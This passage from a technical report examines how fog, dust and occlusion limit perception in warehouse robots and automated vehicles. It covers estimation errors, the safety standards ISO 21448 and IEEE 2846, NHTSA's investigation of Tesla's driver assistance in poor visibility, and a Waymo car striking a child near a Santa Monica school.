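where $J$ is the object's brightness in clear air and $d$ its distance. Suppose a dark shelf has a clear-air brightness of 50, the fog has a brightness of 200 and the camera measures 125. Half the light from the shelf is then getting through. If the software overestimates the fog's brightness by 10%, it calculates that about 56% is getting through. Its value of $\beta$ is 16% too low, and it overestimates visibility by 19%. That error is in the dangerous direction, because it permits a higher speed.

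In thick fog, the baselines also have fewer estimates of $\beta$ to combine, so their statistical method is less reliable when the robot most needs it.

Estimating visibility from a single image is difficult too. *AIR-VIEW* (2025), a dataset for aviation, cites an earlier comparison of standard neural networks in which the best was 52% accurate. Airports instead use instruments that measure how much light the air blocks or scatters. A warehouse could install a similar instrument, but it would measure the air at only one spot and might miss a dust cloud in another aisle.

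Another approach is to change the sensor's settings. *Hybrid Human-Machine Perception via Adaptive LiDAR for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) tested this in simulation. In clear air, a standard laser scanner detected an approaching vehicle a median of about 5.8 s before it arrived. At a fog density of 25%, this fell to around 4.5 s. Scanners that adapted their range to where the driver was looking kept roughly the clear-air warning time. Adapting the resolution alone did not have this benefit.

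For a safety proof, an average error is not enough. The robot needs a lower bound on its range and a known probability that the bound is correct. If tests showed that an estimate of 4 m could be up to a third too high, the designer would have to use 3 m, which would lower the warehouse robot's permitted speed from 2.4 m/s to 1.9 m/s. The tests would have to cover the materials and lighting in the actual building.

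The estimate also has to arrive quickly. If the software checks for dust ten times a second and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the robot will slow down unnecessarily about once every ten seconds. Requiring five positive checks in a row would almost eliminate false alarms if the errors were independent, but it would add about half a second to the response. The robot then needs another half second to slow from 2.4 m/s to 1.3 m/s, so it would drive too fast for about a second after a sudden cloud of dust.

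### What the standards require

The scanner in the dusty aisle is not broken, so a standard that covers only component failures would not apply to the accident. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers such cases under "safety of the intended functionality", which means the absence of unreasonable risk from inadequate specification or performance, even when nothing has malfunctioned. A typical hazard of this kind is a camera dazzled by low sun.

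Under the standard, developers have to identify the conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour, assess the risk, improve the system where necessary and test the result. The aim is to reduce both known and unknown dangerous scenarios. Developers also have to keep watching for new problems once the vehicle is in use. They should therefore include fog, glare and occlusion in the safety analysis from the start. The standard does not set a universal detection range or an acceptable miss rate.

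IEEE 2846 (2022) lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers of automated vehicles must consider in their safety models for a set of driving scenarios. These assumptions cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour, such as how fast others may move or how hard they may brake. The standard does not set the numerical values. A developer therefore has to state a maximum speed for a pedestrian who may step out from behind a van, but people can still dispute whether 5 km/h is enough for a running child.

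Both standards apply to road vehicles, not to warehouse robots, although a warehouse designer could use the same approach.

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

On 17 October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an evaluation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" driver assistance after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. The system uses only cameras to observe the road, and a human driver must supervise it. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software that was supposed to detect when the cameras' view had worsened.

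By the time the evaluation closed on 18 March 2026, the regulator had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

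Tesla began developing an update to the degradation software in June 2024. Its own analysis indicated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company has said publicly that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. The regulator remains concerned about both the original and the updated software, and believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

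The evaluation became an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The document that opened this stage has the same title and lists six more incidents for NHTSA to examine. An engineering analysis is not a finding that a defect exists. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after 13 October 2026, still describes the investigation as at this stage.

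NHTSA's questions to Tesla closely match what a verifier would need to know. In its letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the regulator asked for the system's maximum detection distance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how long the system takes to recognise the others after they first come into view. It requested the numbers of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the degradation software. It also asked about changes Tesla had made to reduce unnecessary braking, and whether these had led to more misses. Tesla's response was due by 12 August 2026.

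In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its degradation alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, according to the letter. A system that hands control to a driver needs the additional assumption that the driver will notice the alert and have time to act. The regulator notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities.

The case concerns whether software can detect when its visibility has dropped and whether it detects the vehicles ahead. The published documents do not establish how much failure at either task contributed to any particular crash. They also do not mention a formal proof, so the case provides evidence about the assumptions but not about the verification methods.

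### A child between two vehicles

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a preliminary account on 3 March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). It reported that five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and quickly crossed the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) in daylight on a dry road. It braked, but hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately afterwards. She reported minor injuries.

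The regulator's description differs in one respect. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened a separate investigation on 28 January, states that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said its system had detected the child and slowed the car (The Washington Times, 2026).

If Waymo's statement is correct, the detector eventually reported the child. The case then mainly tests the assumptions about whether hidden people might step out and how fast they might move. The car was still moving when it hit her, which a guarantee of passive safety would rule out. The documents don't indicate that Waymo claimed such a guarantee.

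The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 12 m earlier. A planner that relied on the signed zone to decide when to expect children would have relaxed its assumptions just before the collision. The documents do not show how Waymo's planner chose its speed. The regulator is examining whether the car was cautious enough given the time of day, the nearby school and the children in the area, and whether it kept to the speed limits.

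Neither document gives the distance at which the girl came into view, her running speed or the car's speed at impact. Without these figures, nobody can calculate whether the car could have stopped in time, or what approach speed would have prevented the collision. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its account.
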